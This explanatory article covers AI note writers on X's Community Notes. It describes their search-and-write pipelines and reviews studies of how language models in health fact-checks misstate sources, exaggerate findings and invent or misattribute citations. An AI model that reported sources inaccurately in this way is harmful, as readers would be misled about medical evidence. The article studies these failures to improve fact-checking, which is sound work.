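# Fact-check notes on health misinformation written by language models: factual error, exaggeration and misleading framing

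## What health notes are and how language models write them

Community Notes is the fact-checking program of the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context, and each note links to a source. Other volunteers vote on whether the public should see the notes. X started the program in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Since September 2025 it has also accepted notes from AI note writers, which are automated accounts that propose notes written by a language model. By June 2026 these accounts supplied more than half of the notes shown to the public.

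Health notes respond to posts about topics such as vaccines, drugs, diets and outbreaks. An AI note writer often cites a health agency or a study, which it has to summarize in a sentence or two. It can misstate the source even when the source is reliable.

### From flag to public note

Users can request a note on a post, and X also counts indirect signals, such as replies asking its chatbot Grok whether the post is true. Human contributors may write about any post, while AI writers choose from feeds that X compiles from these requests and signals. Both human and AI writers select at least one reason for calling the post misleading. X's *Create a Community Note*, a specification for developers, lists options including factual error, outdated information and missing important context. X allows 280 characters of text and requires a source link. A link counts as one character regardless of its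 length, so citing a second study takes almost no extra space, but any explanation of what the studies found has to fit into about 45 words.

Other contributors then rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the ratings determine which of three statuses it gets. A note that is "Currently Rated Helpful" appears beneath the post for everyone. Notes that are "Currently Rated Not Helpful" stay out of public view, as do those marked "Needs More Ratings", the status where every note starts and most stay. In practice, a note needs at least five ratings to become Not Helpful and ten to become Helpful, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The name "Needs More Ratings" is a little misleading, because a note with dozens of mostly positive ratings can keep that status if the approval came from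 one political side, as *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) explains.

That follows from the scoring algorithm, which rewards agreement between raters who usually disagree. It codes each rating as 1, 0.5 or 0, and its core model estimates the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n, where μ is a baseline for all ratings and i_u reflects how generous the rater is. The two f terms place rater and note on a scale that the algorithm infers from past ratings. Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that this scale closely tracks left and right in politics. If only one side likes a note, the product f_u·f_n accounts for those ratings and the note's own term, i_n, stays low. The product can't account for approval from both sides, so that approval raises i_n, and the note becomes Helpful once i_n passes a threshold. The algorithm also pulls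 i_n toward zero, which holds back notes with few ratings. The cited source affects the calculation only through how raters judge it.

### Why health notes invite automation

For *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 30,791 English-language health notes that contributors had written up to August 2025, just before the first AI writers began writing notes. The median wait for a first note was 10.4 hours, counted from when the post went up according to their table, but from when it was flagged according to their introduction. For one post in ten, the first note took over two days. After the first note, a first verdict of Helpful or Not Helpful took a median of 7.2 more hours.

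Of the 30,791 notes, 87.9% stayed in "Needs More Ratings" and never got a verdict. Only 2,971 (9.6%) were labelled Helpful. Misleading health posts come in bursts around outbreaks, vaccine announcements and policy disputes, so a correction that arrives the next day misses much of its audience.

A language model can search for sources and draft a note much faster than a volunteer can. Health has many authoritative sources to search, and it was one of the topics where raters most clearly preferred notes from Li and Bakker's AI writer to notes written by people.

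It is less clear how much time automation saves. An AI writer has to wait for a post to enter a feed, and in the smallest feed, the only one open to newcomers, the median post is 604 minutes old when it appears. Human volunteers took about as long, ten hours, to produce a first health note. In the largest feed the median is 185 minutes, but X restricts that feed to accounts whose Helpful notes outnumbered their Not Helpful ones by at least 100 over the past 90 days. X's own AI writer has access to it, and on posts where both it and someone else propose a note, it is first 60% of the time.

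The wait for a verdict has barely changed. Purnell, who analyzed seven months of public data for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, found a median of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The feed and verdict figures cover all topics, not just health. Writing notes faster does not ease the shortage of raters and may make it worse.

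### Who runs the AI writers

Purnell counted 93 AI notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. In March they made up 12.7% of all proposed notes, and their share rose most steeply after that. Alexios Mantzarlis of the online publication Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May. Miller and colleagues report that in June one system, the Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached Helpful status.

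Automation has mostly added notes. The daily number of Helpful notes, human and AI combined, rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If humans and AI wrote the same shares of these notes in September as in June, volunteers were producing at least a tenth fewer Helpful notes than a year before. Automation may therefore have displaced some human notes, but far fewer than it added.

The Community Writer, the biggest of the new fact-checkers, belongs to X's own Community Notes team, which now sits within the company SpaceXAI and runs the system through several accounts. Miller and colleagues are that team, so their account should settle the matter. Mantzarlis described the new fact-checkers as a tiny group of "hobbyists and researchers", which is wrong for the biggest of them. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumors and works outside the team, also attributes the six dominant AI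 note writers to X itself in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026).

X tells its users that notes do not represent its viewpoint and that its teams cannot edit them. This is still formally true, because the Community Writer uses the same public interface as everyone else's software and its notes need the same votes. But X's staff now choose the models, prompts and filters behind half of the notes readers see.

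Of 65 accounts that began X's entry test, 32 later published notes and 19 were still active in June 2026, some of them run by X itself. Independent operators have included Li and Bakker, who ran an account from MIT, and DiResta, who runs one for election rumors and approves each note by hand.

The entry test covers an account's 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small model that predicts whether raters will see a note as addressing the post's claim without adding an opinion. An account that passes gets a daily quota that grows with its net success rate, which is the number of Helpful notes minus Not Helpful ones, as a share of the total. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. An account could meet all these requirements while misreporting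 its sources, as long as the links worked and raters approved of the notes.

X added a second route for AI text in February 2026 with Collaborative Notes, in which Grok writes a draft and contributors rate it and suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, counted 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts by early May.

Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok and YouTube have adopted some form of community notes, but X appears to be the only platform that publishes AI-written ones. Tom's Guide's *X is letting AI bots write fact-checks* described automated note writing as a first when X announced it in 2025. Under the guidelines in Meta's *Community Notes*, contributors write notes of up to 500 characters with a source link.

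### Five steps from post to note

AI note writers use different models and numbers of filters, but their basic pipeline is much the same. Li and Bakker's is a convenient example because they documented it fully and released the code. Their pipeline published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026.

1. Read the post. The program gathers the text, the time of posting, any post that it quotes or replies to, and the images or a video thumbnail.
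2. Search. Li and Bakker had the model Grok-4-fast search both the web and X. CrowdNotes+, the experimental system of Wu and colleagues, generates several differently worded queries and then picks the most useful results. Some good sources are out of reach: DiResta found that state and local government sites frequently block automated readers, so her bot often has to wait for a journalist to publish the same facts.
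3. Extract passages. A medical paper is far longer than the note needs, so the system cuts each page into pieces and keeps what bears on the post. CrowdNotes+ keeps the single best-matching piece from each source. That extract is the source passage, the part of the cited page that the model has in front of it when it writes.
4. Write. The model composes the note from the post and the source passages. Engineers call this combination of searching and writing retrieval-augmented generation. The model can also decline. Li and Bakker's writer dropped 29.0% of posts as unlikely to strike people as misleading and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. Such a decision to write or publish nothing is an abstention.
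5. Check. Li and Bakker's program confirmed that the link worked and the text was short enough, then ran the draft through ClaimOpinion. The Community Writer has more filters, and they mostly estimate whether raters will approve.

Errors that make a note misrepresent its source can enter at several stages. If the sentence that limits a study's finding falls outside the extract, the writing model never receives it. In Li and Bakker's system, one model does the research and another, GPT-5-mini, writes the note from the research output, so the first model's misreading of a source can carry over into the note. None of the system's three final checks compares the finished text with the cited page.

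### Faithful notes and accurate notes

A note is faithful if it reports what its source says, and accurate if it is true, whatever the source says. A note with one of these properties usually, but not always, has the other.

Wu and colleagues describe a human-written note that was accurate but not faithful to its source. A post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people, and the note correctly called this false. But it cited an Association page about obesity, diabetes, kidney disease and heart risk, which does not mention COVID-19 vaccines and so neither supports nor refutes the claim. Raters still voted the note helpful.

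A note can also be faithful to its source but wrong, if the source is wrong or out of date. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. A note that quoted this announcement against someone who warned of airborne spread would have repeated the error.

Wu and colleagues, like other researchers, use "correctness" to mean faithfulness, so a note can score 100% for correctness and still misinform people.

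Readers need to know a few terms to judge whether a note is faithful to a medical source. In a trial, researchers decide who gets the treatment, usually at random, so they can show that the treatment caused a difference between the groups. In an observational study, researchers only record what people already do. People who take a drug may be older or sicker than people who don't, and that alone can produce a difference in their health outcomes.

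Suppose an observational study follows users of a sleeping pill for a year. Two in 1,000 users develop a heart rhythm disorder, compared with one in 1,000 people who don't take it. The relative risk, one group's rate divided by the other's, is 2. The absolute risk, a person's chance of getting the disorder, differs by only one in 1,000. Reviewers would also grade the certainty of the evidence, which is how confident they are that the true effect is close to the estimate. GRADE, a widely used scale, runs from very low to high and normally starts observational studies at low.

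A note citing this study could go wrong in three ways. An unsupported claim is a statement that the cited source contradicts or does not contain, such as "regulators have banned this pill". Exaggeration means stating a finding as stronger, broader, more certain or more causal than the source does, as in "this pill causes heart rhythm disorders". Misleading framing uses true statements to lead readers to a false conclusion. It is often done by selective quotation, which means reporting a true part of the source and leaving out the part that changes its meaning. For example, the study does report that users had twice the risk, but if a note leaves out the one in 1,000 figure, many readers will conclude that the pill is dangerous.

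## Finding and selecting medical sources

A note can be faithful to a medical source only if the search finds that source and the model writing the note receives the relevant part. CrowdNotes+ is a good example because Wu and colleagues published its prompts and tested two of its search steps separately.

### How CrowdNotes+ searches

The model first writes several search queries based on the post, worded to find different kinds of pages. One post in the test set said that Anthony Fauci, the former US infectious disease official, now admitted that COVID vaccines cause myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), "particularly in young men". The model wrote three queries to find Fauci's own statements, reports from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and studies comparing the risk after infection with the risk after vaccination. The program runs each query through Google,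 merges the top results and removes duplicates. Because every query is based on the post, a slanted premise in the post can carry over into the results.

A model then picks sources from this pool one at a time. In each round, it reads the title, short summary and web address of every remaining result and names the most useful one, which is then removed from the pool. The prompt defines a useful result as relevant, likely to add background, and reliable enough to be worth retrieving. In the experiments, the number of rounds matched the number of links in the human note on the same post, which averaged about two for notes that raters found Helpful and 1.4 for those they found Not Helpful.

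The model makes this choice without opening any of the pages. A press release often has a plainer title and summary than the study it promotes, so it can look more useful. The prompt lists the results still in the pool but not those already chosen, so nothing prompts the model to pick a second source that covers what the first lacks. For the Fauci post, the pool included two CDC pages, a paper in the medical journal *JAMA* and an American Heart Association news release on infection versus vaccination. The model picked two rebuttals of viral claims about Fauci and no study.

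Next, the program downloads each chosen page, removes headers, footers, menus and reference lists, and splits the rest into overlapping passages of 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words. An embedding model converts the post and each passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that are similar in meaning. The program selects the passage whose list is closest to the post's as the source passage.

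This works well for a fact-check, which usually repeats a claim and answers it in the same paragraph. In a research paper, the text that most resembles a false post about a vaccine injury is the text about vaccine injuries, while the limitations, subgroup results and conclusion may be several pages away. An extract from a page written for the public can also leave out the answer. For a post that blamed aluminum cookware for Alzheimer's disease, one extract came from an article whose title is a question about whether the two are connected, but the part that Wu and colleagues print describes where aluminum is used and how it gets into food. Three other sources for that note supplied the answer, but many notes have only one or two sources.

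The note on the Fauci post ended by saying that research shows myocarditis is more frequent after infection than after vaccination. Neither source passage contains that comparison, at least in the abridged form that Wu and colleagues print. The comparison is correct for the population as a whole, but the review *Myocarditis Associated with COVID-19 Vaccination* reports the opposite for men under 40 after a second dose of mRNA-1273, Moderna's vaccine. *Risks of myocarditis, pericarditis, and cardiac arrhythmias* reports that, among everyone under 40, the rate of myocarditis rose about 21-fold in the four weeks after that dose and about fourfold after a positive COVID test. The first figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 4 to 107), and the increase after Pfizer's vaccine was slightly smaller than after infection. Even so, the post was about young men, and the note used a comparison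 that holds for the whole population.

### What one passage leaves out

*Excess mortality across countries in the Western World since the COVID-19 pandemic* (Mostert, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) compared deaths in 47 countries from 2020 to 2022 with the number expected from earlier trends. The difference, known as excess deaths, was about 3.1 million. Some people cited the paper as evidence that COVID vaccines had killed large numbers of people, although it measured only how many people died and when. The journal retracted it in August 2026.

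Suppose a post cites this study as proof that vaccines caused millions of deaths, and a note writer retrieves the paper to check. The best-matching passage would depend on the embedding model, but a strong candidate is a paragraph in the introduction about suspected vaccine injuries. It contains many figures and, at about 350 words, is long enough to fill the extract by itself.

| Part of the paper | What it contains | In the extract? |
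|---|---|---|
| Introduction, on suspected injuries | More serious adverse events in the vaccine group of Pfizer's trial; reports of deaths after vaccination | Yes |
| Results | 1.03 million excess deaths in 2020, 1.26 million in 2021, 0.81 million in 2022 | No |
| Table in the discussion | The 47 countries grouped by how far deaths exceeded expectations each year | No |
| Discussion, on causes | Separating the effects of infection, lockdowns and vaccines is "the next step" | No |
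| Limitations | Figures for 2022 are preliminary; no breakdown by age or sex | No |
| Conclusion | Calls for data on causes of death and an investigation | No |

A good correction would use the parts of the paper that the extract omits. A third of the excess deaths occurred in 2020, when hardly anyone had been vaccinated because the first Western countries began only that December. The paper also lists separating the causes as work still to do. A model that has only the paragraph on injuries would have to correct the post using text that seems to support it.

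Another candidate passage, in the discussion section, lists further suspicions about mRNA vaccines. It would probably include a remark that detailed cause-of-death data are lacking, but it would still leave out the yearly totals, the limitations and the conclusion.

### What the search steps contribute

Wu and colleagues removed the varied queries and the usefulness step in turn and scored the resulting notes. The overall score is the percentage of notes that pass three successive automatic checks, for relevant sources, undistorted reporting and probable helpfulness. With OpenAI's model o3, the score fell from 81.15% to 74.30% without varied queries and to 71.93% without the usefulness step. With MedGemma-27B, a smaller medical model, it fell from 69.25% to 64.75% and 58.36% respectively.

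For o3, nearly all the benefit of varied queries came on posts where a human note had already reached Helpful status. Without varied queries, the score on those posts dropped from 92.11% to 79.50%, while the score on other posts dropped from 70.19% to 69.09%. The reason isn't obvious. The experiment is also a poor test of the damage done by extraction, because the model judge that checks for distortion receives the same short passages as the writer. If the extract lacks a limitation, the judge can't detect that the note left it out.

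Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 with web search judge whether the model's sources or the human contributor's were more useful for each of the 1,268 posts in their test set. The sources chosen by o3 won 65.85% of the time, lost 22.48% and tied in the rest. MedGemma-27B's won 57.57% and lost 33.20%. The models drew more on health agencies than people did, and less on news media, social media and general health sites.

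This probably overstates o3's advantage over a competent volunteer. Half of the human source sets came from notes that raters had judged Not Helpful. Only 71.45% of those notes had a source passage that the relevance judge rated relevant, compared with 91.96% for o3. The gap was much smaller among the Helpful notes, at 89.27% for the human sources and 95.74% for o3. The judge and o3 also come from the same company and may be biased toward similar sources.

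To find out why human evidence sometimes won, two experts read 100 such cases and identified four causes, and GPT-4.1 then sorted the remaining cases among them:

- The model missed the central claim of the post and retrieved pages that merely shared its keywords.
- It treated all sources alike instead of weighing their credibility and authority.
- It chose pages too technical for ordinary readers.
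- It failed to combine several sources into one conclusion.

Some items in this list can conflict. A journal article is a better authority than a press release but harder to read, so a system that learns to avoid complaints about weak sources may draw complaints about difficult ones, and vice versa.

### Blocked and paywalled pages

CrowdNotes+ ran on a fixed set of old posts. DiResta built a program for live use, in which several models sort incoming requests about US elections, draft notes and check one another's work. She found that getting the facts was harder than she had expected. Some government sites block automated readers, and officials often explain an incident on Facebook or X, where a person can read the post but her program can't necessarily retrieve it. She could pay X for access, or pay for Grok. Otherwise the program depends on journalists, fact-checkers and aggregators.

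Her experience concerns election offices. Health agencies may be easier to read, and CDC pages did at least turn up in the CrowdNotes+ search. If a health note has to rely on a news story, though, the model is summarizing a reporter's summary of the study, which may leave out the study's limitations.

Blocking also leaves a higher proportion of misinformation among the sites that AI crawlers are allowed to read. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) examined robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the automated programs it does not want. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Reputable sites kept adding restrictions between September 2023 and May 2025, while the rate for misinformation sites stayed below 10%. The effect on a note writer depends on which crawler fetches its pages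 and whether that crawler obeys the file.

Paywalls cause a partial version of the same problem, since a program that can't get past one usually reads only the abstract. The same happens when the link goes to PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a volunteer responded to the claim that COVID vaccines had caused a spike in cancer by linking to a PubMed record, which reports a 7.3% fall in cancer diagnoses after the pandemic began. The model wrote its note from that record, without the paper's full methods or discussion.

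An abstract can still be a better guide than a matched passage. The abstract of the excess-deaths paper gives the yearly totals, describes the 2022 data as preliminary and does not mention vaccine injuries. Giving the writing model both the abstract and the best-matching passage would take little extra computation and probably prevent some errors, but CrowdNotes+ takes only one passage per source.

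### Retracted and outdated sources

BMJ Group, which publishes *BMJ Public Health*, announced an expression of concern about the excess-deaths paper in June 2024, explaining that the researchers had looked at trends and not causes. It retracted the paper on 11 August 2026. According to Retraction Watch's article *BMJ Group retracts paper on COVID-19 vaccines and mortality*, the retraction notice cited "misinformation in the discussion regarding the possible causes of excess mortality" and an inadequate account of how little of the work was original. Mostert and Hoogland disagreed with the retraction. The other two authors requested it but did not accept that the paper contained misinformation.

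So the journal objected mainly to the discussion of causes, which is the kind of text a similarity search would favor for a post about vaccine deaths. The warning also does not always accompany the paper. A copy downloaded from the journal's site on 1 July 2026, two years after the expression of concern, does not mention it on the first page. On a journal's web page, CrowdNotes+ might remove a retraction banner along with the header. If the banner remained, it would probably be in a different passage from the one that matched the post.

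Language models rarely recognize retracted papers from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention online. GPT OSS 120B did best, identifying 18% as retracted, and DeepSeek R1 did worst, identifying 12%. Many of the wrong answers said only that the text gave no sign of a retraction. When a model did recognize a retraction, any detailed reason it gave was usually wrong.

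Note writers can search the web, so they ought to do better than that. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers, with five questions about each. The questions ranged from a general overview of the topic to why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools sold specifically for research did not do so for any paper. In the topic overviews, the tools included between 2 and 8 of the 15 papers without a warning. Under the strict scoring, a tool got no credit for calling a retracted paper "heavily criticized".

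*AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three models one question about the subject of each of a set of retracted stem cell papers. Of the 93 answers from each model, 74 from ChatGPT-4o, 53 from Grok 3 and one from DeepSeek relied on retracted articles. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which article a question was about, so DeepSeek's low count may reflect a failure to identify the articles rather than caution.

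These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may check more often, but it would be safer not to depend on the model. A program could look up each paper in a database such as Retraction Watch's and add "RETRACTED:" to the titles of retracted papers before the writing model sees the text. Three papers in Thelwall's comparison set already had that label at the start of their titles, and the models recognized the retraction in eight of nine attempts when given the full texts. Wu and colleagues describe no such lookup in CrowdNotes+, and Li and Bakker's final checks don't include one.

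Outdated guidance is harder to catch, because an agency that changes its advice doesn't retract the old page. The pool for the Fauci post contained a current CDC page on myocarditis and an archived one. The selection prompt covers relevance, background and reliability, but not dates. The clearest sign that the second page was old was the word "archive" in its address. The model happened to choose neither page. Wu and colleagues restricted searches by date, but only to exclude pages newer than the human note.

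### Searching for what is missing

CrowdNotes+ searches for pages related to the post. In *GitSearch* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), a model first lists what a reader would need to know and then searches for that. Each entry describes a gap, such as an unsupported claim, a vague reference or missing context, and includes a suggested query and a severity score from 1 to 5. If people have already written notes that never got a verdict, the model also uses their disagreements as clues. A second model call searches the web for information on the most serious gaps and writes a short article from the results. A third call turns the article into a note, with web search switched off so that it can't add new material.

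For a political post about an unnamed bill, the list included which bill it was, and the search then found the law and the record of the vote. For the Fauci post, it would have been useful to list the risk in young men, by vaccine and dose.

Singh and colleagues compared this with an ordinary web search by the same model. Two evaluators assessed notes on 100 posts, 50 each, and preferred the gap-directed note 59% of the time. Its helpfulness averaged 3.87 on a five-point scale, against 3.44 for the note from the ordinary search. Factual accuracy (0.99 and 0.96 on a scale up to 1) and support from the cited sources hardly differed. The gap-directed notes did better at covering the necessary context, scoring 0.87 against 0.65. This is encouraging for health notes, because true statements usually mislead by leaving out context.

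But the evidence is limited. With 100 posts, a 59% win rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Both systems made one search call, but GitSearch also made extra model calls before and after it, so better search may not account for the whole difference. All the posts were about US politics, and Singh and colleagues say that the method remains untested on health. Their notes also scored higher on posts from May 2025 than on posts from the following three months. They suggest this is because the web had accumulated more evidence about the older events. If so, the method would be weakest in the first days of an outbreak.

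The gap list has another weakness that matters for medicine. Singh and colleagues found that their categories work poorly when a claim has many sources but the sources are bad. For example, if a post cites a retracted paper on vaccine deaths and news stories about it, looking for gaps won't reveal the problem because no sources are missing.

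## Claims the cited source does not support

Even with a good source and the right passage, a model can still write something the source does not back up. There are four ways this can happen. The invented sleeping-pill study, in which users had twice the usual rate of a heart rhythm disorder, gives an example of each:

- The source does not exist. The note links to another study of the pill that nobody ever carried out.
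- The source exists but does not address the claim. The note says that the pill is unsafe in pregnancy, and the study contains nothing about pregnancy.
- The source contradicts the claim. The note says that users had no more heart rhythm disorders than anyone else.
- The source supports only part of the claim. The note says that users had twice the rate of heart rhythm disorders and strokes, but the researchers never counted strokes.

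X requires links to work, which catches most invented sources but none of the other faults. A contradiction is fairly easy to prove, since one sentence from the source is usually enough. A checker has to read the whole source to show that it does not address a claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that whether the source is reliable enough to use is a separate question.

### How the errors get in

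Language models learn a great deal of medicine in training and don't reliably separate it from the source passage. If the passage gives the risk after vaccination but not after infection, the model may add the missing risk from its training, and the note will look as if one source covered both. The comparison of myocarditis rates in the Fauci note may have arisen this way. These added claims are often true, so it is easy to miss that the cited source doesn't support them.

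Language models make more mistakes when they combine sources than when they summarize one. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three deep-research systems, which run many searches and pass the results from model to model until the last one assembles a long report with citations. In one system, MS-Agent, the model that summarized single web pages made mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences, compared with 46.6% for the model that turned the summaries into research notes and 61.6% for the one that wrote the chapters. The page summaries came from the weakest model in the system, GPT-5 nano, so lack of ability doesn't explain the higher error rates in the later stages. The gap is partly due to the study also counting missing or incomplete citations as mistakes, since a summary of one page has only one source to cite.

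In a health note, the model might take the risk after infection from one study and the risk after vaccination from another, although the two studies covered different age groups. The note would then contain a comparison that appears in neither study.

Hirsch and colleagues told the final model to avoid information that had no citation and gave it extracts from the original pages instead of another model's notes. With these two simple changes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by about five percentage points. Li and Bakker's two-model note writer might benefit from the same changes.

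A model can also attach a correct detail to the wrong subject. Medical abstracts often give several percentages in one sentence, and a model can assign one of them to the wrong outcome or group. It can also confuse the day an agency announced a rule with the day the rule took effect when a page gives both. Misattribution is a particular risk when the source is a fact-check, because an article that rebuts a false claim usually quotes it first, and a model that summarizes it carelessly can attribute the claim to the agency that denied it. Searching the source for the number or quotation won't expose these errors, because the source does contain it.

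Some systems write first and look for sources afterwards. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, had models answer biomedical questions without citations, then searched PubMed for each statement and attached the closest papers. The attached papers fully supported 79.7% of statements with GPT-4o and 60.9% with the much smaller Llama-3-8B. The search matches papers to statements by subject, so an attached paper may disagree with the statement. Models did worse when they cited from memory. The smaller models produced references that were wrong, invented or badly formatted, while GPT-4o formatted its references well but cited nothing from 2018 or later. MedCite's own method, which searches both before and after writing, beat the existing methods in the comparison.

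In May 2025, US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. issued the "Make America Healthy Again" report on health policy. According to the Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, the Washington Post checked the report's 522 footnotes and found wrong authors and studies that did not exist. Some links contained "oaicite", a marker from OpenAI's software. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, adds that the report mischaracterized some real papers. An updated version replaced the fake citations with sources that backed the findings, rewording some findings and leaving others unchanged. Checking the links would have caught the invented studies but not the mischaracterized ones.

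### Checking a note statement by statement

A sentence that makes three claims can be right about only two of them, so evaluators usually split a text into statements of one fact each. Princeton CITP's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* applies this method to AI-written medical conclusions, with doctors validating each part of the procedure.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, add two steps that suit fact-checks. They rewrite each statement so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "it" with the name of the drug. They also set aside statements that only report what others say. For example, "Posts claim that the vaccine causes cancer" does not assert that the vaccine causes cancer, and a checker that treated it as an assertion would wrongly find a contradiction.

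Take a post claiming that half of all references in medical papers are wrong. An AI writer might answer with this invented note, which links to the abstract of a real paper, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025):

A 2025 review of 46 studies found that 8% of quotations in medical papers were wrong. Errors were about as common in surgery as in other fields. They were rarer in leading journals and have declined in recent years, as more editors check references.

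"Quotation" here means any statement that a paper attributes to a source, whether or not it uses the source's words.

| Statement | What the abstract contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The review covered 46 studies | 46 studies | Supported |
| 8% of quotations were wrong | 16.9% were wrong; 8.0% had major errors | Contradicted |
| Errors were about as common in surgery as elsewhere | Nothing on surgery | Not addressed |
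| Errors were rarer in leading journals | A weak link between higher impact factor and fewer errors | Supported |
| Errors have declined in recent years | No improvement over time | Contradicted |
| More editors check references | A call for better editorial processes, but no data on them | Not addressed |

The note is right that the post is wrong, since 16.9% is far below half, but the abstract supports only two of the note's six statements. The full paper supports a third statement, because its subgroup analysis found no significant difference in total errors between surgical and other fields. A checker that reads only the abstract will therefore wrongly reject that statement.

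If it weren't split, the last sentence of the note would count as partly supported. In MedCite, a judge gives a sentence 1 if the source supports all of it, 0.5 if it supports part and 0 if it supports none. Citation precision is the share of citations that score above 0, and citation recall is the share of sentences that score 1 when the judge reads all their sources together. The last sentence, with its one partly supporting link, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 0%. A developer who published only the precision could make this note writer look very good.

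### SourceCheckup

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), Kevin Wu and colleagues (not the Wu who led the CrowdNotes+ paper) used a system called SourceCheckup to check 58,000 statements against their cited sources. The statements came from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), covered five models and 1,200 questions.

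For the 2024 version, the researchers took 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's patient website, the physicians' reference UpToDate and Reddit's r/AskDocs forum. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page. A doctor reviewed 100 of the questions and found that all matched their page and had an answer. Each model then gave a short answer to each question, with a list of sources.

GPT-4 split the answers into statements. For example, it turned a sentence giving the rate of an iron-overload disease in men and in women into one statement for each sex. A doctor compared 330 statements with the 72 answers they came from and found that all 330 were in the answers and that GPT-4 had missed only six others.

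The program downloaded the cited pages, and GPT-4 compared every statement with every source cited in the same answer. A statement passed if at least one source supported it, even if the model had cited that source for a different statement. An answer passed only if all its statements passed.

| Model | Working links | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
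| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Web search nearly eliminated dead links, but the cited sources still did not support about three in ten statements. The 2025 version found almost the same for GPT-4o with web search, with about 30% of statements unsupported and nearly half of answers not fully supported.

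To test GPT-4 as a judge, three doctors assessed 284 pairs of statements and cited sources. GPT-4 agreed with their majority view 88.0% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time on average. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a majority view is easier to match than one person's. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors 81% to 88% of the time, so it did about as well as another doctor would. The doctors also reviewed 110 pairs that GPT-4 had marked unsupported in answers from GPT-4 with web search, and confirmed 105 of them.

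The headline figures are probably too pessimistic for note writers in one respect. GPT-4 with web search gave no sources in over 20% of its answers, which lowered its score. Of the answers that did cite sources, at least about 68% were fully supported. X rejects notes without a link, so the 68% figure is the better guide.

The sources GPT-4 cited when using web search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to Mayo Clinic questions, but only about 30% of its answers to Reddit questions. Kevin Wu and colleagues suggest that users' questions may contain false premises, which models tend to accept. Health notes are meant to answer posts that contain such premises.

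### What newer tests found

Invented sources seem to be less of a problem now, at least in short lists. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, published in July 2026, found none in cardiology when the researchers asked for up to ten references. When they asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh item. A note with two links is well below the length at which these errors appeared.

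Other tests have been less reassuring. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses given were invented. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, published in January 2026, GPT-5 scored higher than the average senior resident on an orthopaedic exam but invented or misrepresented a third of its references. This happened in correct answers as well as wrong ones.

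An audit's publication date can mislead readers about when the chatbots were tested. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* reports that an audit published in April 2026 found that none of five chatbots gave a fully accurate reference list on health topics prone to misinformation. The researchers had questioned the chatbots in February 2025 (HealthDay, 2026).

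A bigger problem is that real sources often don't support the claims they are cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as deep-research agents on general topics. Among the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported the claims only 39% to 77% of the time. Newer models were not consistently better. The rate of support fell from 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54.2% for its successor, Opus 4.6, and from 58.8% for GPT-5.2 to 47.7% for GPT-5.4.

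Both models scored lower when they could search more. With at most two tool calls, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored about 80%. With up to 150, GPT-5.4 fell to 17% and Opus 4.6 to 58%, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues think models mix up facts when they have too many passages to combine, which would fit what Hirsch and colleagues found. A note writer needs only a few sources, so the 80% figure is probably more relevant to it.

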